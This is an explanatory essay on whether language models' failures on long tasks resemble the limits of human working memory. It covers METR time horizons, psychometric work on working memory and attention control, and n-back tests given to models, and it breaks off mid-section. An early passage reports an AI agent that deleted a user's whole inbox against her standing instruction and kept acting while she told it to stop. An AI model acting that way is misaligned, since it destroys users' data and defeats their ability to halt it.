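# Does long-task failure in language models resemble the limits of human working memory?

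## The question, and the background it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, succeed less often as their tasks get longer. People lose track of long tasks too, and psychologists trace part of that failure to the limits of working memory, the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person uses it. This similarity raises the question of whether models fail for a comparable reason. The answer matters in practice because a well-known measure of AI progress rates each model by the length of the tasks it can finish. If long tasks draw on a memory-like ability distinct from general competence, that measure combines two abilities that could improve at different speeds. Otherwise, a task's length is roughly a measure of its difficulty.

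### A lost instruction and a lost sum

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the software around the model replaces older text with a shorter summary to make room. According to Yue, her condition disappeared in that step. The agent then deleted her entire inbox, as Fortune (2026) reported, and kept going while she sent it messages to stop. Losing the earlier condition cannot explain why it didn't stop, since those messages were the newest text in the exchange. Perhaps they sat in a queue while the agent was busy.

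Agents often go wrong even though the information they need is still in their input. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated airline customer who claimed to hold Gold status. The agent looked up the record, which listed an ordinary member, but later issued compensation based on the claim. The researchers call this pattern "behavioral state decay", in which information that should shape later actions stops influencing them, even though it may remain in the model's input.

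*Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016) reports an experiment in which 52 psychology students added sets of eleven single digits scattered at random over a sheet of paper. The students kept their hands flat on the table, so they couldn't point or count on their fingers. They had to remember a running total, keep track of which digits it already included, and pick the next one. They got 56.0% of the sums right, but only 26.9% when they also had to repeat the word "the" aloud, which occupies the inner speech that people use to rehearse a number.

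The same students did better when the digits were on movable wooden tokens, getting 63.5% correct in silence and 44.6% while repeating "the", though only the second gain was too large to put down to chance. A token pushed aside is a record that the student no longer has to keep in mind. A language model always has a record of this kind in the text in front of it. The airline customer's status was written in that text and the model still went wrong, whereas the student had to keep the running total in their head.

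### What a language model has to work with

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's learned parameters don't change during this process, so its only information about the current task, beyond what it learned in training, comes from the text so far.

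The model uses that text through an operation called attention, which has little to do with attention in psychology. At each new position, the model scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from each position according to its weight. Old text does not fade with time in this scheme, but it competes with other text for weight. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than every other token. The standard formula gives it a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + n), where n is the number of other tokens. Its weight is about 60% among a hundred others and about 1.5% among ten thousand. Real models run many attention operations in parallel and can learn much sharper scores, so this example only illustrates how length could hurt a system that has erased nothing.

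The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once. In current models it is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, while human working memory holds only a handful of items. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in later steps, much as a student refers back to workings in a margin.

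An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. This software, called the scaffold, runs the loop, supplies the tools and any notes that persist, and cuts or summarises text when the context window fills up. So when an agent breaks a rule that it read an hour earlier, the scaffold may have dropped the rule, or the rule may still be in the window but have too little weight to affect the next step. The model may also have taken the rule into account but misapplied it, which is a failure of reasoning rather than memory.

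### Working memory and two ways to measure it

In the early 1970s, many psychologists assumed that the short-term store, which lets a person repeat back a phone number, also held the information people work with when they think. But there was evidence against this from a patient who could repeat only two digits yet showed no general impairment in learning or comprehension. In *Working Memory* (1974), Baddeley and Hitch tested the assumption by filling the short-term store and observing the effect on reasoning.

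Their volunteers read sentences such as "A is not preceded by B", each followed by a pair of letters, and judged as fast as they could whether the sentence was true of the pair. Holding one or two extra letters in mind made no reliable difference. With six letters, the effect depended on the instructions. People told to treat reasoning and recall as equally important reasoned at nearly their normal speed, but recalled only 3.7 of the six letters, compared with 5.5 when they did not have to reason in between. Those told that their reasoning would count only if their recall was perfect slowed from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds per sentence.

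Those people might have been rehearsing the letters first and reasoning afterwards. So Baddeley and Hitch had another group recite six random digits aloud while they reasoned. Reasoning times rose from 2.79 to 4.27 seconds, and rose most for the grammatically harder sentences. Reciting "the" or counting to six slowed people far less, so moving the mouth was not the main problem. Baddeley and Hitch proposed that people have a limited "work space" that they can divide between storing and processing. Working memory differs from short-term storage because it does both.

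Working memory's capacity depends on what one counts. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the two classic estimates. George Miller's was about seven unrelated items, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. Nelson Cowan's was about four chunks, where a chunk is a group that already means something to the person. For example, 911 007 101 123 is twelve digits but only four chunks. Cowan's figure is the better estimate of the raw limit. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports that he arrived at four, plus or minus one, from data in which people had little chance to group items or use long-term memory. When experimenters also block silent rehearsal, people recall about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. The number also varies with the material, from around eight digits to one or two shaded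 cubes.

Working memory capacity, the quantity on which people differ, is an estimate from several tests, and two kinds of test come up again and again. One is complex span, which makes people remember and process by turns. *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence Comprehension* describes a common version, operation span. A trial runs like this:

- A sum appears, for example (1 × 2) + 1 = ?, and the person solves it and clicks.
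- A digit appears, and the person judges whether it is the right answer.
- A letter appears for 800 milliseconds. The person must remember it.
- Another sum follows, then another digit and another letter, until the set contains between three and seven letters.
- The person picks out the letters in the order in which they came.

The score is the number of letters recalled in the right position, out of 75 over the whole test. The sums are easy and are there to keep the person from rehearsing the letters.

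The other test is the n-back. Items appear one at a time in a long stream, and for each one the person says whether it matches the item n places earlier. *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control* gives letter-by-letter examples for n = 2. In the sequence t, d, m, d, the right answer for m is "no", because the letter two places back was t, and the right answer for the final d is "yes". In t, h, d, d, the last letter is a lure. It matches the letter just before it, but the letter two places back was h, so the right answer is "no". The sequence d, h, m, d also ends in a lure, because the final d matches the letter three places back. Lures make people slower and less accurate. People can reject most non-matching letters because they don't feel familiar, but a lure does feel familiar, so rejecting it requires remembering where each letter appeared.

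Waris, Soveri and colleagues (2017), in *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data*, gave both kinds of test online to 711 adults. They repeatedly reminded people not to take notes, and excluded 38 who admitted to using outside aids. A language model that takes the same test as text is, in effect, taking notes throughout, because every earlier item stays in its context window, so equal scores for a person and a model would not mean equal capacities.

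### What a time horizon measures

Most of the evidence that longer tasks are harder for models comes from the time horizon, a measure developed by the research non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

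METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the current suite has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on every task, normally six times. A program scores each run as a success or a failure.

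The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success, METR's original method assumes

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

and finds the α and β that best match the model's record. Every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. To take made-up numbers, a model with β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, and would still finish nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

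A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long human experts take. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR notes that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. The formula doesn't include the number of steps the model took or the amount of text it had to keep track of.

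A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can be far from 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Something other than length therefore explains much of the difference between tasks. It could be missing specialist knowledge, for example, or a trap in one particular task.

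Still, METR's idea of a long task does involve memory. Its typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. But longer tasks of the debugging kind probably also demand more expertise, judgement and steps, and measuring tasks by how long they take humans does not separate these demands from memory.

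The human times are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The suite runs short of tasks at the top end, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure even as they grow.

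### Symptoms, mechanism and structure

The claim that long-task failure resembles the limits of working memory could mean that the two look the same from outside, that they have the same cause, or that long-task reliability relates to a model's other abilities as working memory capacity relates to a person's. Any of these could be true without the others. The two could look the same without sharing a cause, since compaction makes an agent appear forgetful by a process that has no obvious counterpart in someone adding up digits. A shared cause need not produce a separate ability. If whatever improves a model in general also improves its use of old text, the two will rise together and tests will not be able to distinguish them. A separate ability could also appear for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, a company that trained its models on unusually many long tasks might raise their scores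 on long tasks alone.

One way to compare models with people is to look at their patterns of error. People forget more when they have more to remember, when a second task competes for the same capacity, and when something misleading appears, so we can check whether models do too. *Did You Forget What I Asked (2026)* borrows the idea of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, and gives models a task together with an instruction about the form of the answer. Models often failed to follow instructions that applied at the end, such as a required closing phrase, while compliance with rules about what to avoid stayed at or near 100%. This resembles human forgetting, but the two kinds of instruction are not equally easy to satisfy by chance. A model can obey a ban on certain words simply because it would not have used them anyway, whereas it would not produce a specific closing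 phrase by chance.

Names for symptoms can also imply more about the cause than is known. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage (2026)* classifies a range of agent failures as "catastrophic forgetting", including web agents that stop applying a filter such as "new only". It attributes these failures to constraints that drift out of the active context or that later subgoals overwrite, which are different faults and would need different repairs.

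To find the cause of a failure, one has to change a single thing and see whether the failure goes away. Long tasks can fail often even when memory is perfect. A model that performs each step correctly with 99% probability, and never recovers from a slip, will finish a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents (2026)* proposes a comparison that separates this buildup of errors from other causes. The agent does the same task under the same safety rule, which is either restated in the current request or present only in the earlier history. An agent that follows the rule only when it is restated evidently understands the rule and can do the task. The comparison leaves open whether the old rule had been cut from the text or was still there but had no effect.

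Wu and colleagues tried a remedy in which a second model kept notes on the task and could insert a short reminder before each of the agent's steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, successes on 85 command-line tasks rose from 32 to 39, and the success rate on 278 simulated customer-service tasks rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. These gains are not good evidence of a memory fault, because the reminders came from Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. In a follow-up comparison on the customer-service tasks, the complete system reached 61.2%, while a version with no stored notes, in which the second model watched recent events and gave advice, reached 60.8%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the second model's advice rather than its stored notes. When Opus 4.6 was both agent and note-keeper, it completed two more of the 85 command-line tasks. The best evidence for memory comes from the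 airline tasks in the customer-service set, where success was 78.0% with the notes and 62.0% without them, but there were only 50 of these tasks.

The claim about structure concerns differences between individuals, so no single run can settle it. Psychologists give many people many tests and see which scores rise and fall together. From that pattern they infer latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that would explain it. A general factor is one that all the tests share. A separable factor still explains differences in scores after the general factor is removed. For people, the question is how separable working memory capacity is from attention control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction or habit, and from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems for which learned knowledge is not enough.

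Waris and colleagues expected that tests of holding information might measure a different ability from tests of continually updating it, but they found no evidence of this. The model that best explained the scores had a general factor, a factor for verbal and numerical material, and a factor for visual and spatial material.

For models, the same exercise needs scores from many models on many tasks, both long and short. METR's curves already provide a hint, because a model with a particular weakness on long tasks would have a steeper curve than other models, which means a larger β. Nguyen and Fithian compared a version of METR's method in which each model has its own β with one in which all models share a single value. The shared version predicted held-out results better on eleven of twelve measures. When all models share a slope, a single number per model describes its whole curve, so the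 curve cannot represent a separate ability on long tasks. However, the shared version could also have predicted better because 228 tasks may be too few to estimate each model's slope precisely.

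## How psychologists separate working memory from attention control and fluid reasoning

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so working memory and reasoning would correlate to some extent even if they had no special connection. For more than thirty years, psychologists have studied how strong the connection is and what explains it. They now largely agree that it is strong, but disagree about whether attention control explains it.

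### How test scores become evidence of an ability

Every test of working memory also measures other things. In operation span, people memorize letters shown between sums, so their scores also depend on how quick they are at arithmetic and how well they slept. Researchers therefore give several tests that use different material but should all depend on working memory. If people who score high on one test tend to score high on the others, the tests have convergent validity. They have discriminant validity if they also correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities.

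A bad night's sleep is a source of random error, which is fairly easy to correct for. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people, and researchers can estimate it by checking how well different parts of the test agree. Random error in one test has nothing to do with random error in another, so it doesn't make the two sets of scores move together. But it does spread each set out, and a correlation is the shared movement divided by the two spreads. Error therefore makes correlations too small, and the standard correction is

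r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose a span test with a reliability of .80 correlates at .42 with a reasoning test whose reliability is .70. The square root of .80 × .70 is about .75, so the corrected correlation is .42/.75, or .56. The proportion of variance that the tests share is the square of their correlation, so the correction raises it from 18% to 31%. The formula is less trustworthy when reliabilities are low. For tests with reliabilities of .40 and .50, an observed correlation of .45 would be corrected to 1.01, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

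Skill at arithmetic is harder to deal with. Someone who is quick at sums today will be quick tomorrow, so this advantage counts as reliable even though it isn't working memory. Confirmatory factor analysis addresses this by using several tests at once. The researcher states in advance which latent factor each test belongs to. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with its own factor. Two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. For tests of different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. Software estimates the loadings and the correlation between the factors by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed correlations together.

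This also lets researchers test whether two abilities are really one. They fit the model twice, once letting the correlation between the factors take any value and once fixing it at 1. If fixing the correlation makes the fit significantly worse, the tests are measuring two abilities.

### The link with reasoning, and what is left without storage

In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) compared working memory with reasoning in four studies, with 723, 412, 415 and 594 participants. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of their memory tests, in which a person sees the letters H, N, C, then the instruction "Add 4", and must answer L, R, G. Moving a single letter along the alphabet is easy, but it is hard to remember the finished letters while working out the next. The working-memory and reasoning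 factors correlated at between .80 and .90, which is the basis for the paper's title.

Some of that agreement may come from the choice of tests. One item in Kyllonen and Christal's battery states that the animals come before the furniture, the dog before the cat, and the lamp before the couch. Each statement disappears after five seconds, and the person then picks the correct order of the four words from eight options. This takes deduction as well as memory, and a memory test that requires deduction will correlate with reasoning tests partly because it also measures reasoning.

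Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999), in *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence*, relied mainly on tests that required less reasoning. They tested 133 undergraduates at the University of South Carolina. The students' scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, ranged from 300 to the maximum of 800. Three of the tests were complex spans, in which the students remembered words or digits while solving sums, reading sentences aloud or counting blue circles. Three were simple spans, in which they only repeated back a list of words, sometimes rhyming and sometimes in reverse order. Two tests built on abstract figures measured fluid reasoning, which most of this literature calls fluid intelligence. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the person picks the piece that completes a pattern.

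The researchers tested whether complex and simple spans measure the same thing. A model with a single memory factor fit the six span tests badly, with a misfit statistic of 32.59, where a correct model would average 9. A two-factor model fit better, with a statistic of 10.96 against an expected average of 8. The two factors, working memory and short-term storage, correlated at .68, so they overlapped a great deal but weren't identical.

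They then asked which of the two accounts for the link with reasoning. Estimated scores on the three factors correlated at .40 for working memory and reasoning, .24 for short-term memory and reasoning, and .54 for the two kinds of memory. Taking out of working memory whatever it shares with short-term memory leaves a correlation with reasoning of

(.40 − .24 × .54) / √(1 − .54²) = .32

The same calculation with the two kinds of memory swapped gives .03. In the full latent-factor model, which is less affected by error, the part of working memory not shared with simple storage correlated with reasoning at .49. So people who are good at complex span tend to reason well, and their ability to repeat back a list accounts for little of this. The .03 is imprecise because the sample had only 133 students, so simple storage could still make a small contribution of its own.

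Engle and colleagues also tried a plausible test that failed. Students called out digits at random in time with a tone that sounded every 1.5 seconds. Baddeley had used a similar task to measure the "central executive", the part of working memory that is supposed to direct attention. In this study the task correlated below .2 with every other measure, and the researchers dropped it.

### Why the same literature gave .5 and .85

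In 2005 Ackerman, Beier and Boyle pooled published correlations between individual working-memory tests and individual ability tests. They concluded that working memory capacity shares less than 25% of its variance with either general intelligence or reasoning, which means a correlation below .5. Two groups published objections with higher estimates. Kane, Hambrick and Conway reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and estimated the correlation at .72, or 52% of the variance. Oberauer, Schulze and colleagues reanalysed the data that Ackerman, Beier and Boyle had reported and estimated it at .85, or 72% of the variance. Conway, Getz and colleagues report both estimates in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*.

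Much of the gap comes from whether researchers correlate tests or factors. Suppose the working-memory and reasoning factors correlate at .72, every test loads .7 on its own factor, and every test has a reliability of .80. A span test and a reasoning test would then correlate at .7 × .72 × .7, or .35. Correcting for unreliability raises this to .35/.80, or .44, which is 19% of the variance. The same data could therefore support Ackerman, Beier and Boyle's conclusion or Kane's, depending on whether one reports the correlation between tests or between factors.

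The correction doesn't close the gap because it removes only random error. The scores still reflect skill at sums or familiarity with shape puzzles, which lowers the correlation. A loading of .7 is realistic. Two tests with that loading would correlate at .49, and complex span tests correlated with one another at .39 to .51 in a 2004 study that Conway and colleagues describe.

The low figure is the relevant one for predicting how someone who did well on one span test will do on one reasoning test. The higher figures are closer to the true relationship between the two abilities, though they depend on a good mix of tests. If all the memory tests used words, a memory factor would include some verbal skill, which could raise or lower its correlation with reasoning.

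The two sides' views were also closer than their numbers. Kane, Hambrick and Conway agreed that working memory capacity and fluid reasoning are not the same thing. Oberauer's group considered working memory capacity a very strong predictor of reasoning ability and a possible explanation of it, and called research on working memory capacity "psychology's best hope to date to understand intelligence". Beier replied to both sets of objections in *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*. The title restates a point that neither group had denied, and even a correlation of .85 leaves 28% of the variance unshared.

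### Engle's explanation: attention control

Engle and colleagues proposed that the link between complex span and reasoning comes from controlled attention rather than storage. Controlled attention is the ability to keep information active when something else competes with it. In their example, a person parking at a shopping mall for the first time can usually remember where the car is even after they have stopped thinking about it. If they park there every week, memories of earlier spaces get in the way, so it matters much more to have kept today's space in mind. The same ability should help people keep hold of a goal when habit pulls them towards something else.

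An earlier experiment by Conway and Engle tested a simpler explanation, that people who find the sums easy have more effort to spare for the words. They adjusted the difficulty of the arithmetic for each person so that everyone got about 75%, 85% or 95% of the sums right. The correlation between recall and reading comprehension stayed the same, though it should have weakened if skill at the sums were behind it. It is also hard to see why skill at arithmetic, reading sentences and counting circles would each help people complete a pattern of shapes.

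The weakness in Engle's case was that the 1999 study did not measure attention control directly. The .49 describes whatever complex span involves beyond simple span, which the researchers isolated by subtraction and inferred was attention. In a footnote, they called this conclusion "at best, an educated conjecture" and said a future study should include tests of attention control.

Such tests already existed. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, which is harder when the word names a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. In the flanker task, they respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. In the antisaccade task, something flashes on one side of the screen, and they have to look quickly to the other side to identify a symbol that appears there briefly. According to Engle's theory, people who do well at these tasks should have large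 working memory capacities and reason well. The results were mixed, probably in part because some of the tasks rank people badly.

### The reliability paradox

Almost everyone slows down when the word and the ink conflict in the Stroop task, so experimenters can count on finding the Stroop effect in a new group. Hedge, Powell and Sumner pointed out in 2018 that tasks like this often fail to give consistent differences between individuals, a problem known as the reliability paradox. Draheim, Tsukahara and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox Approach to Improving the Measurement of Attention Control* (2021) that experimenters want a task in which people react alike, because variation between people obscures the difference between conditions. But a study of individual differences needs that variation. If a conflicting word slowed everyone by exactly 100 milliseconds, the effect would replicate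 every time, and any differences between people's scores would be measurement noise.

The usual way of scoring the task makes things worse. Researchers subtract a person's average time on easy trials from their average time on conflict trials, to remove general speed and isolate control. When the two averages are equally spread out across people, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability of the two times − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

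Suppose each average has an excellent reliability of .90, and the two correlate at .80 because fast people are fast on both. The reliability of the difference is then only (.90 − .80)/(1 − .80), or .50, because subtraction removes most of the stable differences between people but keeps the error from both averages. If two tasks scored this way had a true correlation of .60, researchers would observe .30.

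Subtracting easy-trial times from conflict-trial times also doesn't reliably remove differences in general speed. Rey-Mermet, Gade and colleagues (2019), in *Is executive control related to working memory capacity and fluid intelligence?*, compare a fast person who takes 400 milliseconds on easy trials and 600 on conflict trials with a slow person who takes 600 and 900. Conflict multiplies both people's times by 1.5, which suggests they handle it equally well. But the differences are 200 and 300 milliseconds, so the slow person appears to have worse control. A factor built from such scores might therefore measure speed. Since speed also tends to correlate with reasoning, the factor could show the link to reasoning that Engle's theory predicts, but because of speed rather than control. Response times also depend on how people weigh speed against accuracy, so a careless person who answers fast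 and makes mistakes can get a better score than a careful one.

### Is there one ability to control attention?

Rey-Mermet and colleagues noticed that in many earlier studies that did find an attention-control factor, the factor came mostly from one test, usually the antisaccade. Unlike most attention-control tests, the antisaccade is scored on accuracy, as are tests of working memory and reasoning, so the similar scoring could explain some of its correlation with them.

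They therefore designed a study in which every control test scored accuracy. They first adjusted each person's time limit until that person reached a set level of accuracy on neutral trials, which contain no conflict. They then kept the limit fixed and gave trials with and without conflict. A person who struggled with the conflict would answer too late or wrongly, and both counted as errors, so it no longer mattered whether they preferred speed or accuracy. The score was the drop in accuracy caused by conflict.

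The new scores were reliable but still didn't form a factor. Working memory capacity and fluid reasoning formed distinct but correlated factors, as usual, and neither was related to the individual control tests. Rey-Mermet and colleagues concluded that there may be no general ability to control attention, so someone could be good at ignoring a printed word but poor at ignoring a flash.

Draheim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed results from 396 people who took existing, modified and new attention tests. The tests that scored accuracy were more reliable than the standard Stroop and flanker tasks and correlated better with one another. They formed a coherent factor that fully accounted for the relationship between working memory capacity and fluid reasoning. Among people with the same level of attention control, those with larger working memory capacities did not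 tend to reason better. Engle, a co-author of the study, had conjectured this in 1999.

They blame the earlier failures on poor measurement, especially the use of scores based on differences between response times. Their main example is a 2018 study by Rey-Mermet's group, where only 11% of the correlations between control tests exceeded .20. The difference scores had an average reliability of .64. But low reliability cannot be the whole explanation. With two tests of that reliability, an observed correlation of .20 corrects to .20/.64, or about .31, so most pairs of tests would have been only weakly related even without random error. The correction doesn't allow for differences in how people trade speed for accuracy, which might have hidden stronger relationships.

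Scoring accuracy instead of speed can't explain the disagreement either, because Rey-Mermet's 2019 study also scored accuracy. A more likely reason is that Rey-Mermet and colleagues subtracted accuracy on conflict-free trials from accuracy on conflict trials to isolate control from everything else. Draheim and colleagues regard differences in accuracy as no better than differences in time. Subtraction may remove so much of the variation between people that nothing is left to correlate. Without subtraction, though, a score reflects everything the task requires, including sharp perception and the general ability that affects performance on all mental tests. An attention-control factor built from such scores might account for the link between working memory and reasoning because it contains some of the general ability they have in common.

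In 2020, Hedge and colleagues added to that worry by reanalysing data from Stroop, flanker and similar tasks. They used a mathematical model of decisions to divide performance into components. Processing speed and caution correlated strongly across tasks, but the components for handling conflict did not. Their simulations also showed that even strongly related conflict components could produce only weak correlations in people's responses, so weak correlations don't prove that control is specific to each task. *Measures of Cognitive Control Fail to Form a Coherent Factor*, a 2022 conference presentation by Rey-Mermet and others, keeps to the sceptical view; according to the second half of its title, methodological limitations "cannot explain that away".

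A rival explanation is that complex span and reasoning both depend on binding, the ability to keep temporary links in mind, such as which letter came in which position. Reasoning needs such links, for instance, to track which rule applies to which row of a pattern. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008) favour this explanation in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence*. They found that the extra time people need to switch tasks, a common measure of control, was unrelated to intelligence.

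In tests of updating, 111 people had to keep replacing old items with new ones. Their scores fit this view better than Engle's. Reasoning correlated with the part of performance that reflected keeping the items in mind, but not with the part specific to updating, which made up only 15% of the differences between people.

### Two working-memory tests that barely agree

The n-back, which asks people to match items in a stream, and complex span are both standard tests of working memory, but scores on the two correlate weakly. In 2007 Kane and colleagues gave both tests to 129 people and found weak or no correlations, although both tests were reliable. Across 20 samples, the average correlation is .20, with a 95% confidence interval of .16 to .24. Complex span correlates more strongly with scores on language comprehension tests, at .30 to .52.

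Complex span and the n-back may involve different ways of remembering. Complex span requires people to recall a list, while the n-back only requires them to recognise an item, often by its familiarity. When researchers changed the n-back to require recall, its correlations with complex span rose to between .38 and .51.

The correlation also depends on who takes the tests. It was .01 among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and .50 among residents of the Chicago area. Correlations between mental tests tend to be lower among people of high ability, so two tests can look unrelated in a study that recruits only from a selective university.

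Factors give different results from individual tests, as they did in the 2005 dispute. In one case, a factor built from updating tests, including a three-back, correlated at .96 with a factor built from complex spans. That figure calls for some caution, because the complex-span factor depended heavily on a single visual test and the three-back was also visual. But it fits with the large online study by Waris and colleagues, which found no separate factor for updating. The n-back and complex span probably both draw on working memory, but each also involves so much else that neither can substitute for the other. In Kane's sample, each test predicted some of the variation in Raven's scores that the other did not.

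### What training shows about cause

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether a larger working memory improves reasoning, researchers have to enlarge it and measure reasoning again. Many have tried, using weeks of practice. People who practise the n-back get better at other versions of the n-back, but most studies find no improvement in complex span. In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. In studies where the comparison group also did some kind of training, they found no convincing evidence that working-memory training improves reasoning. The comparison group needs training too because people may do better simply by expecting to.

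These results don't rule out working memory as a cause of reasoning ability. Practice may have taught people tricks for particular tests, such as chunking, without increasing their working-memory capacity as the experiment intended. The results do show that a higher score on a working-memory test doesn't necessarily mean a larger working memory.

### A general factor without a single cause

The dispute over attention control rests on the assumption that one ability might underlie all these correlations. Conway and colleagues suggest that working memory capacity depends on several mechanisms, including controlling interference, attending to a few items at once, and quickly retrieving information from long-term memory. In 2016 Kovacs and Conway developed a related idea into process overlap theory, which explains how tests can share a general factor even though no single process is involved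 in all of them.

Suppose there are three mental processes, A, B and C, and people's abilities in them are uncorrelated. One test depends equally on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every pair correlates at .5. Factor analysis will find a general factor on which each test has a loading of .71, although no process is common to all three tests. A single ability behind all three could produce exactly the same correlations, so which explanation is right can't be determined from the scores alone.

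In process overlap theory, executive processes, such as keeping to a goal or blocking out a distraction, overlap most because very different kinds of tests need them, whereas only verbal tests need a good vocabulary. Executive processes also act as a bottleneck, since strength in another area can't make up for weakness in them. If a problem requires a verbal step that a person gets right 90% of the time and an executive step they get right 50% of the time, they will solve it 45% of the time. Perfecting the verbal step would raise this only to 50%.

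The theory can explain some results that are hard to explain with a single ability. If complex span depended on processes A and B, the n-back on C and D, and a reasoning test on all four, then complex span and the n-back would not correlate with each other, but each would correlate with reasoning at .71. Real correlations are much less tidy, but Kane's 129 people showed this pattern. Control tests could likewise fail to form a factor if each relied on a different executive process. However, a theory with enough overlapping processes can fit almost any set of correlations, so to test it, researchers need to say beforehand which processes each test uses.

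Working memory capacity, whatever its cause, has met two demanding requirements for a distinct ability. Scores on tests with quite different content correlate well enough to form a factor, and that factor correlates strongly with reasoning, at roughly .7 to .85 in the pooled analyses, without being identical to it. Any proposed new ability should meet the same requirements. First, several different tests of it have to rank people similarly. Second, a model that treats it as distinct from reasoning has to fit the scores better than one that merges the two. It may correlate with general ability, as almost all mental tests do. Psychologists still disagree about whether attention control meets the first requirement, despite decades of research and a plausible theory.

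## Working-memory tests given to language models

In a working-memory test, people have to recall material after it has been taken away, but a language model still has the material in its input. Anyone giving a model such a test therefore has to decide which part of the model to measure.

### Where a model could hold information

One candidate for a model's working memory is its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way from the text to the next token. They are the closest thing a model has to unwritten thought. Their main limit is depth, because a model has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to produce a token. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was". The model has to identify the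 performer as John Lennon, and then his spouse as Yoko Ono, before it writes a word. Research they cite found that models often complete the first step in their early layers but fail to complete the second in the later ones.

A language model's activations remain available after each token because later positions can use them through attention. But the same model computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so they can't preserve a choice that the text leaves open, as a person does when they pick a card, tell nobody and remember it.

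A language model's context window holds text exactly and without rehearsal, whereas a person's working memory holds a few items that fade or get mixed up. The window's size is one limit, but models more often have trouble picking out the relevant part of the text, as with the airline customer's membership status.

The written chain of thought is the best match for Baddeley and Hitch's "work space", because a model both stores intermediate results there and works on them. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating it takes time and tokens, and that standard chat interfaces discard it after each reply.

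Notes that a model saves in files remain available when the scaffold cuts or summarises its context, but they help only if the model wrote down the right things and rereads them. Using such notes in a human working-memory study would count as cheating.

### The n-back dispute

In 2023, Gong, Wan and Wang gave the n-back to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT (*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, 2024). For each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, the model saw 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time. Eight letters in each sequence were matches. The model had to answer "m" for a match and "–" for any other letter.

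Their main score was a standard measure of how well someone tells matches from non-matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the model catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches it wrongly calls matches. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and catching 69% of matches with 31% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.

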